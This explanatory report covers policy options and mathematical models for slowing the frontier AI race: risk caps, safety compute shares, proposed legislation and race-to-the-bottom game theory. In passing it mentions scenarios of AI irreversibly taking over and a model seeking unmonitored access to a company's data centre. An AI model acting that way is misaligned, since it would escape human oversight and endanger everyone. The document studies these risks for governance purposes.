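The rules described so far limit pace as a stand-in for danger. The AI Futures Project would ideally limit the danger itself. Several outside assessors would study a company's plans and estimate the chance that those plans would lead to an existential catastrophe during a set period. The government would average the estimates, and if the average exceeded a limit, for example 1% a month, the company would have to change its plans.

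The assessors would look for plans for specific emergencies, such as a training run that produces a much more capable model than expected, or a model that tries to get unmonitored access to the company's data centre. They would also need evidence that managers would follow those plans when doing so was expensive.

A risk cap could make caution profitable, because it gives a developer that does excellent safety work more room for research than one that does the minimum, unlike fixed shares of computing power. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one both want to start an ambitious training run. The careful developer monitors its models closely and can shut them down quickly, so the assessors put its risk at 0.5% a month, compared with 2% for the careless one. Only the careful developer may go ahead, which gives its rival a commercial reason to copy its precautions. The group suggests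 that companies might even agree to use AI designs that are ten times less efficient but safer, because that would lower each company's risk estimate.

The race would still reward speed, but developers would have to be safe enough to move fast, and they would gain nothing from slowness itself. The cap also slows developers at a better time. Fixed shares cause most of their delay while models are still fairly weak, but a risk cap is strictest later, when mistakes are more dangerous and more capable models can help with safety research.

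The cap's weakness is that it depends on a risk estimate nobody can check, whereas computing power is much easier to count. Companies would press the assessors to find their models safe. A government could use a high estimate to punish a company it disliked, and it would be hard to prove the estimate was biased. The cap may also do little for long-term safety research, since a company can satisfy it by keeping next month's risk low.

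The group's own example shows that a monthly risk cap is a rough tool, because the total risk it permits grows as development slows. The example covers the takeoff period, the time between AI that fully automates coding and AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group supposes that a risk cap could reduce the chance to about 40%, which for three companies means a limit of about 1% a month each. Over 18 months, that limit would permit a 42% total chance of catastrophe. But if the cap stretched the takeoff period to 30 months, the same limit would permit 60%. The government would have to tighten the monthly limit as progress slowed, or set one limit for the whole period.

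Even 1% is a very high risk to allow. The group points out that US aviation rules allow only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

### Who should give up computing power for safety

Extra safety research needs chips that are now doing something else. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks whether they should come from customers or from capability research. The model starts with a developer that spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, 5% on safety research and 45% on customers. It borrows the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project's example. Two relationships do most of the work:

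speed of progress = productivity of research × √(research share × total computing power)

danger in a month = (risk of operating at this level + risk of advancing further) × e^(−safety knowledge)

A developer's speed varies with the square root of its research share, so a developer that halves its share still advances at about 71% of its former speed. Total computing power doubles every six months, which makes up some of the difference, so the takeoff period lasts 22.1 months instead of 18. In the danger formula, each addition to safety knowledge cuts all later danger by the same fraction, so knowledge is worth more if it comes early.

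Gan then lets a regulator take away up to 11.5% of the value that customers would have got from AI during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth. If customers give up the computing power and the developer uses more of it for safety early on, a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed falls to 51%, and a 25% chance falls to 14%. In both cases, the danger summed over the period falls by about half.

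None of this delays any capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research did better by less than one percentage point. If the model is right, more safety research at the current pace could provide much of the benefit people hope to get from pacing.

The size of the effect comes from the danger formula, in which danger falls exponentially as safety knowledge grows. The budget would let the developer hold its safety share at a constant 14.8% instead of 5%. Under the model's assumptions, that nearly threefold increase makes safety knowledge grow only about 36% faster, but the extra knowledge accumulates for 18 months. The benefit would be much smaller if safety lessons from one AI model turned out to be useless for the next.

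Taking compute from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research, because slowing that research delays the point when customers get its chips. Gan assumes in the main case that capability research is over after the takeoff period and that customers then get the chips it used, which raises their share to 95%. If their share ends up below 63.5%, for example because the chips were built for training and don't suit other work, capability research should give up some compute too.

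The answer also changes when the research share starts above about 64%. Taking chips from research is then cheaper even if customers can use every chip it frees. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that capability research would be the cheaper source there. This seriously qualifies the main result, since it means that the cheapest way to fund more safety research at a company like Anthropic would also slow development.

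The model makes several other simplifying assumptions. It has one developer and represents competition from rivals as a 12-month limit on delay. The regulator can see how the developer uses every chip and enforce the rule perfectly. Safety knowledge never goes out of date, and the danger ends with the takeoff period. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is an interpretation of the AI Futures Project's judgment. The 51% figure depends on these choices and is not a forecast.

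The AI Futures Project's proposed shares of computing power would cut only capability research and would give customers more than they have in Gan's starting position. Putting a 5% research share into Gan's formula lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to about 33. The group also assumes that published safety work would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, which reduces the period to about 28 months. The group thinks China would need a year to catch up, so the first delay, of 15 months, would be long enough for that and the second, of 10 months, would not.

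### Amodei's plan

In a September 2026 essay, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would let outside evaluators work inside the company to check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in evaluators and asked governments to make other companies do the same, which the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later encouraged.

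Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. Researchers can learn a great deal from current models, and Amodei believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

None of the three steps sets a speed limit. An evaluator can tell whether a company is obeying a limit, but someone else has to set the limit and punish violations. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) makes this objection to Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, who have an effect only because serious government penalties back them up.

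Agreements between competitors also raise antitrust problems. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. A limit set by law would avoid much of this dispute, since the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

Amodei asked for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill that Anthropic was circulating by October to be weaker than a leading proposal in Congress. Amodei proposed a much firmer plan at the end of November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded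 evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. According to Parekh's summary in *AI* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks when they start training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as at release, and the government or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training.

The speed limit is a waiting period like the one the AI Futures Project had proposed. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports a recommended length of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

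| Measure | Forecasters' options, August 2026 | Anthropic chief's principles, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Yes, as a stopgap | No |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety work | Not among the principles |
| Wait before a new model helps with AI research | About 9 months | 60 to 90 days |
| Condition for going further | Risk below a set limit | Safety and security keep up with capability |

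The length of the wait matters a lot. If a developer finishes a new model every four months, a 90-day wait leaves its researchers at most one model behind the newest, while a nine-month wait leaves them two or three behind. If each model is much better at AI research than the last, the longer wait removes far more of the speed-up that comes from using AI in research. METR, the nonprofit whose evaluators work inside Anthropic, found in November that the company's models were already improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times.

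Amodei's condition for going further would reward caution much as a risk cap would, because a developer whose safety work had kept up could continue. It wouldn't require anyone to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, but regulators would still have to decide how much safety is enough for a given level of capability, and companies would have the same reasons to argue with them.

### Bills before US legislators

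Three bills in Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December 2026, when none had become law.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. This requirement would control deployment but not in-house research. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) had also called for a law putting independent monitors inside every AI company. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is less demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards.

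The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards limiting development. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed. Government evaluators inside the companies would test models before internal use and before release. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast their models become more capable, or on the resources used to build them, such as a maximum research share. CAISI could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research.

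The wording seems to let each company specify its own bounds, so it would produce a common rule only if CAISI held every company to the same bounds. The draft has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. A developer that takes four months per model could finish four more in that time.

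Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by November, when Reason covered it in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026). By then, Casar was also calling for the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

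California may act before Congress does. On 8 December 2026, State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would impose a maximum research share and a waiting period from April 2027. It would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in a year. The bill leaves the size of the share and the length of the wait blank. Lifland and colleagues, who advised one of the bill's sponsoring organisations, think it could, "quite optimistically", provide about a year of extra time.

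They also found a large loophole in it, which is that the limits cover only models whose training took more than 10^25 calculations. Training methods improve so quickly that a new model below that threshold may already be better than the older, larger models the waiting period would allow, and developers could use the new model for research immediately. Developers could also choose how to count their computing power, and would presumably choose the method that made the share used for research look smallest. Independent checks of the figures would not begin until October 2028, a year and a half after the limits took effect.

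## Mathematical models of the race to the bottom

In the earlier example, each of the two developers could only be careful or fast. Since 2013, researchers have built models in which developers can trade a little safety for a little speed, and have used them to find out which features of a race make it dangerous. The researchers had to invent most of the numbers or take them from someone's judgment, so the models are better for comparing different kinds of race than for estimating the danger of the real one.

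### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ. Each team then picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

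A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. A team that cuts its safety level by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But with n teams it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the chance that its AI causes a disaster. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss:

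s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n)

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 1.5, each team chooses a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25%. Armstrong and colleagues also derived formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1.5, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
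|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

In all these cases, more enmity means more danger. A larger µ means less, because a team then gains little advantage by dropping its precautions. More teams also mean more danger, with one exception. If µ is 4, the enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two. Only weak teams take risks under those conditions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

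Knowing how close the race is can make teams take more risks. Suppose everyone knows that the leading team is ahead by 0.2 and the enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could overtake it with a level just under 0.3, and would rather do that than lose. The leader can only prevent this by cutting its own safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. A smaller lead would force it to cut safety further. Proposals to put outside evaluators inside every developer could therefore increase the risk if rivals learn from the evaluators how close the race is.

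### When a small lead doesn't settle the race

The essay *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a reply to this way of thinking from 2018, blames much of the bad news on a "cliff". If the team with the higher score always wins, a team that is slightly behind can turn certain defeat into certain victory by giving up a tiny amount of safety. That is nearly always a good deal, so its rival does the same, and safety drains away. But nobody can predict the winner of a real race so precisely. If a bit more speed brings only a slightly better chance of winning, a developer should cut safety only when

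fall in its chance of building safe AI ÷ rise in its chance of winning < loss if the rival wins

All three are proportions. The last is the share of its expected payoff that the developer would lose if its rival won instead.

For example, a developer might have a 50% chance of winning and an 80% chance that its AI would be safe. Its rival is equally safe, but the developer values the rival's success 40% less than its own. Cutting the chance of safety to 72% to raise the chance of winning to 55% would be a bad trade. Safety would fall by a tenth and the chance of winning would rise by a tenth, so the ratio of the loss to the gain would be 1, which is more than the 0.4 discount on the rival's success. If the same cut raised the chance of winning to 80%, the ratio would be about 0.17 and the cut would be worthwhile.

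A very careful rival can even make a developer more careful. If the developer expects a better outcome from the rival winning than from winning itself, it should move resources into safety. A reckless rival that looks likely to win is harder to deal with. The essay's original algebra for this case was wrong, and a commenter corrected it. Suppose the developer cares only about whether the AI is safe, and would have even odds of winning if it became as reckless as its rival. It should stop cutting safety once its chance of winning reaches 25%, well before it becomes as reckless as the rival.

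Another commenter used the cliff to explain why knowledge is so dangerous in the 2013 model. A team that doesn't know its rivals' capabilities can't tell exactly where the cliff is, so it has less reason to jump. If real races have no cliff, letting developers know more about each other probably does little harm.

That is a good reply to the 2013 results, but it doesn't remove the pressure to hurry. A third commenter thought most of that pressure came from the steady rewards for slightly stronger AI, since developers play hundreds of rounds and get more money and power each time they improve. Early sales created similar pressure in the two-developer example, even without a prize for speed.

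### More developers, or richer ones

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

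They also found that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the danger is so great that achieving AGI has negative expected value, but the firms race anyway because dropping out wouldn't protect them.

This number also determines whether restricting resources such as computing power helps. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. Above the critical number, it also makes a catastrophe more likely, so restrictions both delay AGI and reduce the risk. Below the critical number, more resources make AGI safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so a limit on chips would delay AGI but make it more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues' model of computing prices had a similar reversal, but it depended on how much harder it becomes to make AI safe as AI grows more powerful.

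Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, a government project that put safety first could also help, partly by encouraging private firms to be more careful. A believable promise by one firm to go slower could help too. Under the model, companies also have a selfish reason to ask for rules that bind all of them.

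Limiting the number of competitors has obvious drawbacks, such as higher prices and more power for the remaining firms, and it might not even make the race safer. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had reached nearly the opposite conclusion a year before the joint paper. In that model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more competitive, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe for everyone. The risk depends only on the loosest restrictions, so a developer that is stricter than a rival lowers its own chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the developers end up equally reckless, at a level set by whichever of them most wants to win.

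A single developer would be more careful than several, but two would be less careful than ten if they value winning less than they fear catastrophe. In a simple version of the contest, a developer that loosens its restrictions by 1% raises its chance of winning by 0.25 percentage points against one rival, but by only 0.09 points against nine, because a small edge is less likely to decide the contest when there are so many rivals.

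A government that merged five developers into two would therefore make the race safer in the 2026 model and could make it more reckless in Polborn's. In one model, the danger comes from firms moving resources from safety to speed. In the other, restrictions take no resources to impose, and the danger depends only on how much advantage a developer gains by loosening them. Frontier developers both move resources away from safety and loosen restrictions, so it is hard to know which effect of a merger would be larger.

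Polborn's model supports the point about cliffs. In the model, developers choose the loosest restrictions possible when a small technical advantage is almost certain to decide the contest, even if they care far more about surviving than about winning.

### A catastrophe that hits everyone

It seems natural that a big enough danger would stop a race. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the leader and the follower would suffer equally. Two players are each about to deploy AGI, and the first to do so takes the whole prize. If q is the chance that the AGI is safe, their payoffs are:

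leader = q × prize − (1 − q) × disaster − cost of building it

follower = −(1 − q) × disaster

The size of the disaster appears in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. The difference is q × prize − cost.

Suppose that building AGI costs 10, the AGI has an 80% chance of being safe, and a disaster would otherwise cost each player 400. Leading is better than following if the prize is worth more than 12.5, but the leader can expect to profit from deploying AGI only if the prize is worth more than 112.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". With a prize of 50, for example, the leader expects to lose 50 and the follower expects to lose 80, so both would rather lead.

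Now suppose each player would lose 800 in the disaster. They still prefer to lead when the prize is above 12.5, but leading is profitable only when it is above 212.5. The worse disaster therefore enlarges the suicide region but doesn't make the players more cautious.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't attack can expect to survive. The harm from a nuclear war then counts against attacking but not against waiting. With the first set of numbers, a country would attack only if it valued victory at more than 112.5.

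The algebra is correct, but the conclusion depends heavily on what happens if a player waits. Tan assumes that the other player then deploys an equally dangerous AGI at once. The size of the disaster would matter again if waiting made disaster less likely by giving both players more time for safety research, or if a second developer's work added to the danger. Tan cites a model from the research organisation RAND in which two players can settle into mutual restraint if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan replies that RAND modelled the choice before a race begins, whereas a player in the middle of one has to assume that its rival is speeding up. That may be true in the last weeks before deployment, but it is much less clear in the years before, when developers can still see and respond to what their rivals are doing.

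The disaster also stops cancelling out if a player believes it is safer than its rival, and this makes the race worse. In the first example, suppose one player thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 75% chance. Getting there first would cut the chance of losing 400 by 5 percentage points, which is worth 20 to that player. That exceeds the cost of building AGI, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It rises with the size of the disaster, so the people most worried about AI may have the strongest reason to race.

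For the same reason, Tan doubts that a smaller AI disaster would frighten developers into slowing down. It might still slow the race by persuading governments to change the rewards, and Tan considers two ways to change them.

One is a deposit that a developer would lose if it deployed AGI without a safety certificate. The deposit would appear only in the leader's payoff, so it wouldn't cancel out. Tan calculates that it should be twice each player's loss from the disaster, or 800 in the first example, and accepts that nobody could post such a sum for a global catastrophe. But Tan's formula and text differ on when the developer loses the deposit. In the formula, it loses the deposit only if the AGI turns out to be unsafe. In the text, it loses the deposit for deploying without a certificate, whether or not the AGI is safe. A certain loss deters more than a 20% chance of one, so under the second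 rule a deposit of 160 would be enough, though that is still 16 times the cost of building the AGI.

The other way is to share the prize. If the follower received about 47% of it in the first example, neither player would deploy until the benefit to both outweighed the danger to both. Even a smaller share would raise the value at which they rush to deploy. This is close to the race in which speed no longer affects who wins, but the developers would have to trust the winner to share the prize.

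### How long a racing developer would wait

In Gan's model of prizes and shared hazard, each developer's research adds some danger, so the risk of catastrophe doesn't cancel out completely when a developer compares delaying with continuing. The model covers the takeoff period and is used to calculate the smallest safety gain for which a developer would accept another month of delay.

Three developers each choose one research share and keep it for the whole period. A catastrophe caused by any of them destroys what all three stand to gain. If there is no catastrophe, each keeps the value of its own business, and one of them also wins a prize. The condition has five symbols:

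| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| V | The value of a month: how much one more month of delay reduces cumulative hazard | Changes with the research share |
| r | The monthly discount rate: what a developer loses by getting the same money a month later | 0.25% |
| N | The number of developers | 3 |
| κ | How strongly a head start improves the odds of winning the prize | 0.075 |
| π | The prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain | 0.5 |

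Cumulative hazard is the danger in each month, added up over the takeoff period. Small amounts of it are almost the same as probabilities, so a V of 1% means another month of delay lowers the chance of catastrophe by up to about one percentage point. A 75% chance of catastrophe, however, corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, because the two measures diverge as the hazard grows.

Suppose one developer considers arriving a month earlier. If all of them did so, cumulative hazard would rise by V. But this developer's research is one of N equal sources of hazard, so it would add only V/N.

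The developer gets its money a month sooner, which is worth r, and it also becomes more likely to win the prize. In this contest, each month's lead over a rival multiplies the developer's odds against that rival by e^κ, and a one-year lead multiplies them by about 2.5. Three level developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning, and a one-month lead raises the leader's chance by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is half of what the developers stand to gain, this adds about 2.5% to the leader's expected payoff. The general formula for this second gain is κ(N − 1)π/N.

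The developer has no reason to change its pace when the danger it adds by hurrying equals what it gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a racing developer:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

With the values in the table, Nr is 0.75% and κ(N − 1)π is 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. A developer in the race will therefore accept another month of delay only if it reduces cumulative hazard by at least 0.083.

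Under a common rule, all the developers arrive a month later together. The rule takes account of the whole reduction in hazard, V, and nobody's odds of winning change. The only cost is getting the money later, so the condition is

V = r

A racing developer demands a reduction of about 8.3% to accept a month's delay, roughly 33 times the 0.25% that the developers as a group would accept. Of the 8.3%, discounting accounts for 0.25 percentage points, the hazard externality for 0.5 and the contest for 7.5.

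As developers slow down, each further month of delay removes less danger. Racing developers stop slowing down much earlier than they would under a common rule, with these results:

| Conditions | Research share | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, with κ cut by half | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Speed doesn't affect who wins (κ = 0) | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
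| Common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

To reach the 6% figure, developers would have to nearly stop making models more capable, spending less than a thousandth of their computing power on it for almost six years. They would still reach their goal, because their total computing power would grow nearly 3,000-fold in that time at Gan's assumed rate. It is hard to see who would pay for all those chips while AI was barely improving. If a government could impose only a year's delay, the best common rule would leave a 47% chance of catastrophe. Halving the advantage of a head start would do almost as well, at 49%, without limiting pace.

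Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff. It leaves out customers who would have to wait for better AI and people outside the companies who would suffer in a catastrophe, so it isn't necessarily the best rule for society.

Adding developers also makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model. Two developers require the hazard to fall by 5.0% a month before they accept a delay, three require 8.3% and four require 10.6%. The share of computing power they use for capability research rises from 11% with two developers to 95% with four, which is everything not set aside for safety. Gan gives each new developer its own chips, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool, so the finding that more developers are more dangerous doesn't depend on dividing the pool. Gan also tested a version in which every new developer adds a fixed amount of hazard. The research share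 could then fall as developers joined, but the total risk still rose in every case tested, up to five developers.

Making developers do more safety work helps less than one might expect, because they respond by racing faster. If each had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the racing developers would spend the other 75% on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule, it would be 4%. This is why Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord, which covers safety audits but not speed, to slow the race. But developers who spent 75% on research would have no computing power left to serve customers, whose payments real companies need to buy chips. The model allows this only because Gan leaves out that revenue, so it probably exaggerates how much faster developers would race.

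### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan assumed the speed of the race, choosing κ so that three racing developers would pick a 50% research share. At that share, another month of delay is worth 8.3%. Discounting and the hazard externality explain only 0.75 percentage points of this, so the contest must explain the rest. If real developers also hurry for other reasons, such as early revenue or a belief that the danger is small, the model includes the effect of those reasons in the contest. An assumed share of 25% would give a 66% chance of catastrophe in the race, and a share of 75% would give 79%.

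The share of the risk attributed to the contest also depends on which problem one solves first. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If each developer instead first had to count all the danger from its own research, the chance would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would account for only 39% of the improvement. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the two problems multiply each other, since a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates will take three times as much risk for the same advantage in the contest.

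Delay is useful in the model because safety research continues in the meantime. If developers learned nothing from that research, a slower takeoff would only expose the world to dangerous AI for longer, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the takeoff. As in Gan's model of safety research, the assumed productivity of the research is a judgment with no measurement to check it against.

If the takeoff period would last less than about 13 months at full speed, no value of κ makes developers settle on a 50% research share. With a nine-month takeoff, a developer whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. Such a short takeoff could easily happen, because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts range from 9 to 18 months. If κ stays at 0.075, developers facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their computing power into research.

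Developers in Gan's model choose one research share at the start, so they also can't pause and then speed up again, as real developers can. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose their speed at every moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. When the firms' AIs are equally capable, both firms pause if the AIs are only a little more capable than safety knowledge can handle, and both race if the AIs are far beyond that.

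The most important assumption is probably the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, again borrowed from the AI Futures Project. Gan repeated the calculation with 25%, the forecasting group Samotsvety's 2022 estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100. A common rule would then reduce the risk from 25% to about 4%. The contest explains much less of that difference than it did at 75%: 69% if it is removed first, 20% if it is removed second, and 44% on average. Racing developers would accept a month's delay for a 1.7% reduction in hazard, which is about seven times the common rule's figure rather than 33 times.

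When the risk is below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality are enough to explain the race without the contest. At a 10% risk and a 50% research share, another month of delay is worth 0.63% to developers, less than the 0.75% they demand because of those two factors alone. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%, although those figures also cover futures in which development is slower and safer. If developers share that view of the danger, they would still spend more than half their computing power on capability research under a policy that stopped speed from affecting who wins.

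## What the models imply if arriving late is rewarded

In Gan's model of the race, κ measures how much a head start improves a developer's odds of winning the prize. Speed has no effect on who wins if κ is zero, and the developer that arrives later has the better odds if κ is negative. A prize for safety would choose the winner by some test other than arrival date.

### If speed earns no prize

With κ at zero, each of the three developers has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize, no matter when that developer arrives. In Gan's results, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. The research share falls to 0.33%, so a developer with 100,000 chips would use about 330 of them to make its models more capable.

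Each developer still ignores two-thirds of the danger its research creates, but the only downside of waiting is now that it gets its money later. It will therefore wait another month if doing so reduces the hazard by at least 0.0075, compared with 0.083 in the race.

The result changes little with the length of the takeoff period. Removing the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 16% if takeoff at full speed lasts 9 months, and to about 10% if it lasts 36 months. The starting level of danger matters more. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, developers without a contest still spend 5.2% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 10%, compared with 4% under a common rule.

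*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about countries competing to build a dangerous military technology. In its model, races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

A government can't simply turn the AI market into a lottery, but it could make it easier for customers to switch developers, make the winner share the prize, or try to stop any developer from getting ahead.

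### Publishing every discovery at once

Gan shows that requiring developers to publish every discovery about making AI more capable as soon as they make it would remove both the contest and the hazard externality. The contest would disappear because no developer could get ahead if its rivals learned of each advance immediately.

Publishing all research also removes the hazard externality. When three developers work in secret, one that hurries gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only a third of the danger it adds. If they publish everything, its research advances a frontier that all three share, so in the model the same extra research brings its arrival forward by only a third as much. Because the benefit is now also cut to a third, the developer makes the same trade-off it would under a common rule, and the chance of catastrophe falls to the same 6%.

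Real publication would fall short of this in three ways:

- **Delay.** A developer that publishes three months late can stay up to three months ahead. At Gan's estimate of κ, that lead multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.25.
- **Secrecy.** Developers can keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again.
- **Foreign rivals.** Published discoveries also help developers in other countries, which the model leaves out.

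The developers with the most to publish have the least reason to do so voluntarily. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers that care about their position relative to their best rival. Publishing brings a developer outside help but also helps its rivals. For example, if outside help is worth three months of progress, a trailing developer whose work would save the leader one month gains two months on the leader. A leader whose work would save its nearest rival six months loses three months of its lead. If only the trailing developers publish, the leader gets their discoveries and keeps its own, so publication would probably have to be compulsory.

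The main argument against openness is that it would make the race closer (Bostrom, 2017). Suppose a developer needs six months to make a finished system safe. If it has a long lead, it can stop and do the work, but if everyone has the same algorithms, a less careful developer may overtake it during those six months. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include someone willing to go ahead without safeguards.

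This objection seems right for developers that disagree about the danger. The developers in Gan's model all have the same estimate of it, so when one wants to slow down, the others do too. If one of them thought the danger was negligible, it would keep advancing the shared frontier, and the careful developers would have no lead to use for safety work.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) propose public support for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Cheap alternatives would make being first less valuable. But in a preliminary paper, *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) argues that the leading developer may respond by releasing its own model sooner, to earn what it can before a free rival appears.

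### If lateness earns a prize

Gan doesn't consider negative values of κ, so the figures here extend the formula beyond the paper. V is the reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. With Gan's values for the number of developers, the discount rate and the size of the prize, a developer stops slowing down when

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.0025 + κ × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0075 + κ

| κ | Effect of arriving a year later on a developer's odds against a rival | Hazard reduction it demands for another month's delay |
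|---|---|---|
| 0.075 (Gan's race) | Down 59% | 0.0825 |
| 0 | None | 0.0075 |
| −0.005 | Up 6% | 0.0025, as under a common rule |
| −0.0075 | Up 9% | None |
| −0.01 | Up 13% | Accepts an increase of up to 0.0025 |

A very small reward for lateness is therefore enough to match the common rule. When κ is −0.005, a developer that arrives a year after two rivals that arrive together has a 34.7% chance of winning instead of 33.3%. The reward can be this small because the contest is already gone, so it only has to cancel the hazard externality, which is worth 0.005 a month in Gan's main case.

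If a government left the market's reward for speed in place, a reward for lateness would mostly go toward offsetting it. On a $1 trillion prize, a one-month lead is worth about $17 billion to a developer. The reward for lateness would have to be worth that much a month before it had any effect on who was ahead, and then about $1 billion more to match the common rule.

The right reward is also hard to set. Raising the odds by 6% for a year's delay matches the common rule, but at 9% developers no longer need any safety benefit to accept more delay. A government probably couldn't control the odds that precisely. The right reward depends on the discount rate too. If developers discounted money at 1% a month instead of 0.25%, matching the common rule would take a 27% improvement in the odds.

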